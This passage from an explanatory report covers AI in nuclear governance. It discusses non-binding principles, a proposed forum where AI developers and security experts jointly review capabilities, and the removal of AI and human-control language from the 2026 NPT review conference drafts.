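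The principles are not binding. The secretariat adopted them after the discussions, and the companies and governments that attended did not sign them. Shaw and colleagues report that several states and leading AI companies have endorsed the need for the process to continue, which is a weaker commitment than accepting the principles. The principles also set no thresholds, so a developer could not use them to decide whether a particular model was too helpful with enrichment. They are presented as an agenda for further work, and a second conference is planned for April 2027 with the UN's disarmament research institute and a laboratory at Berkeley.

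In *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue for a permanent forum in which AI developers and outside security experts decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny. This proposal, which underlies the principles, may be the most useful part of the article. Developers see a capability first but may not recognise what it means for a weapons programme, and the nuclear experts who would recognise this often learn of the capability only after release.

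### AI at the 2026 treaty review

Early drafts of the outcome document for the NPT's review conference, held in New York in April and May 2026, mentioned AI. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the second revision called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons and for measures to reduce the risks from AI. The third revision, which the conference president circulated on 21 May, replaced this with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

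The wording on human control had broad support at first. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) names the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among the supporters. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and it was removed. Sethi and Samudra think the nuclear-armed states are keeping the question open to use in later bargaining, although Russia is the only objector they name.

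The final draft kept the general phrase about emerging technologies, as the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records, but contained no specific language on AI-related nuclear risks. The deletion had no formal effect. The president never put the draft forward for adoption, because the United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme and several other disputes remained open (Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026)).

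The loss mattered less for proliferation than accounts of the conference can suggest. The deleted passages dealt with human control of nuclear weapons and interference in command systems, which are concerns in states that already have the bomb. They would not have given the IAEA new tools or limited what an AI model may tell a foreign engineer. The UN General Assembly had also already adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control the previous December. But the members could not keep a sentence that most of them seemed to support, so they are unlikely to agree soon on anything as contentious as controls on AI models.

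States might agree more easily on using AI to help inspectors. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, proposes that members start with technical uses, such as AI to support IAEA safeguards, and leave the more sensitive question of nuclear command for later. Some states would probably object even to this, because an AI system that ranks sites would revive the dispute over the state-level approach, which was about how the agency chooses where to look. The next round of preparatory meetings begins in Vienna in 2028, and the next review conference is due in 2031.
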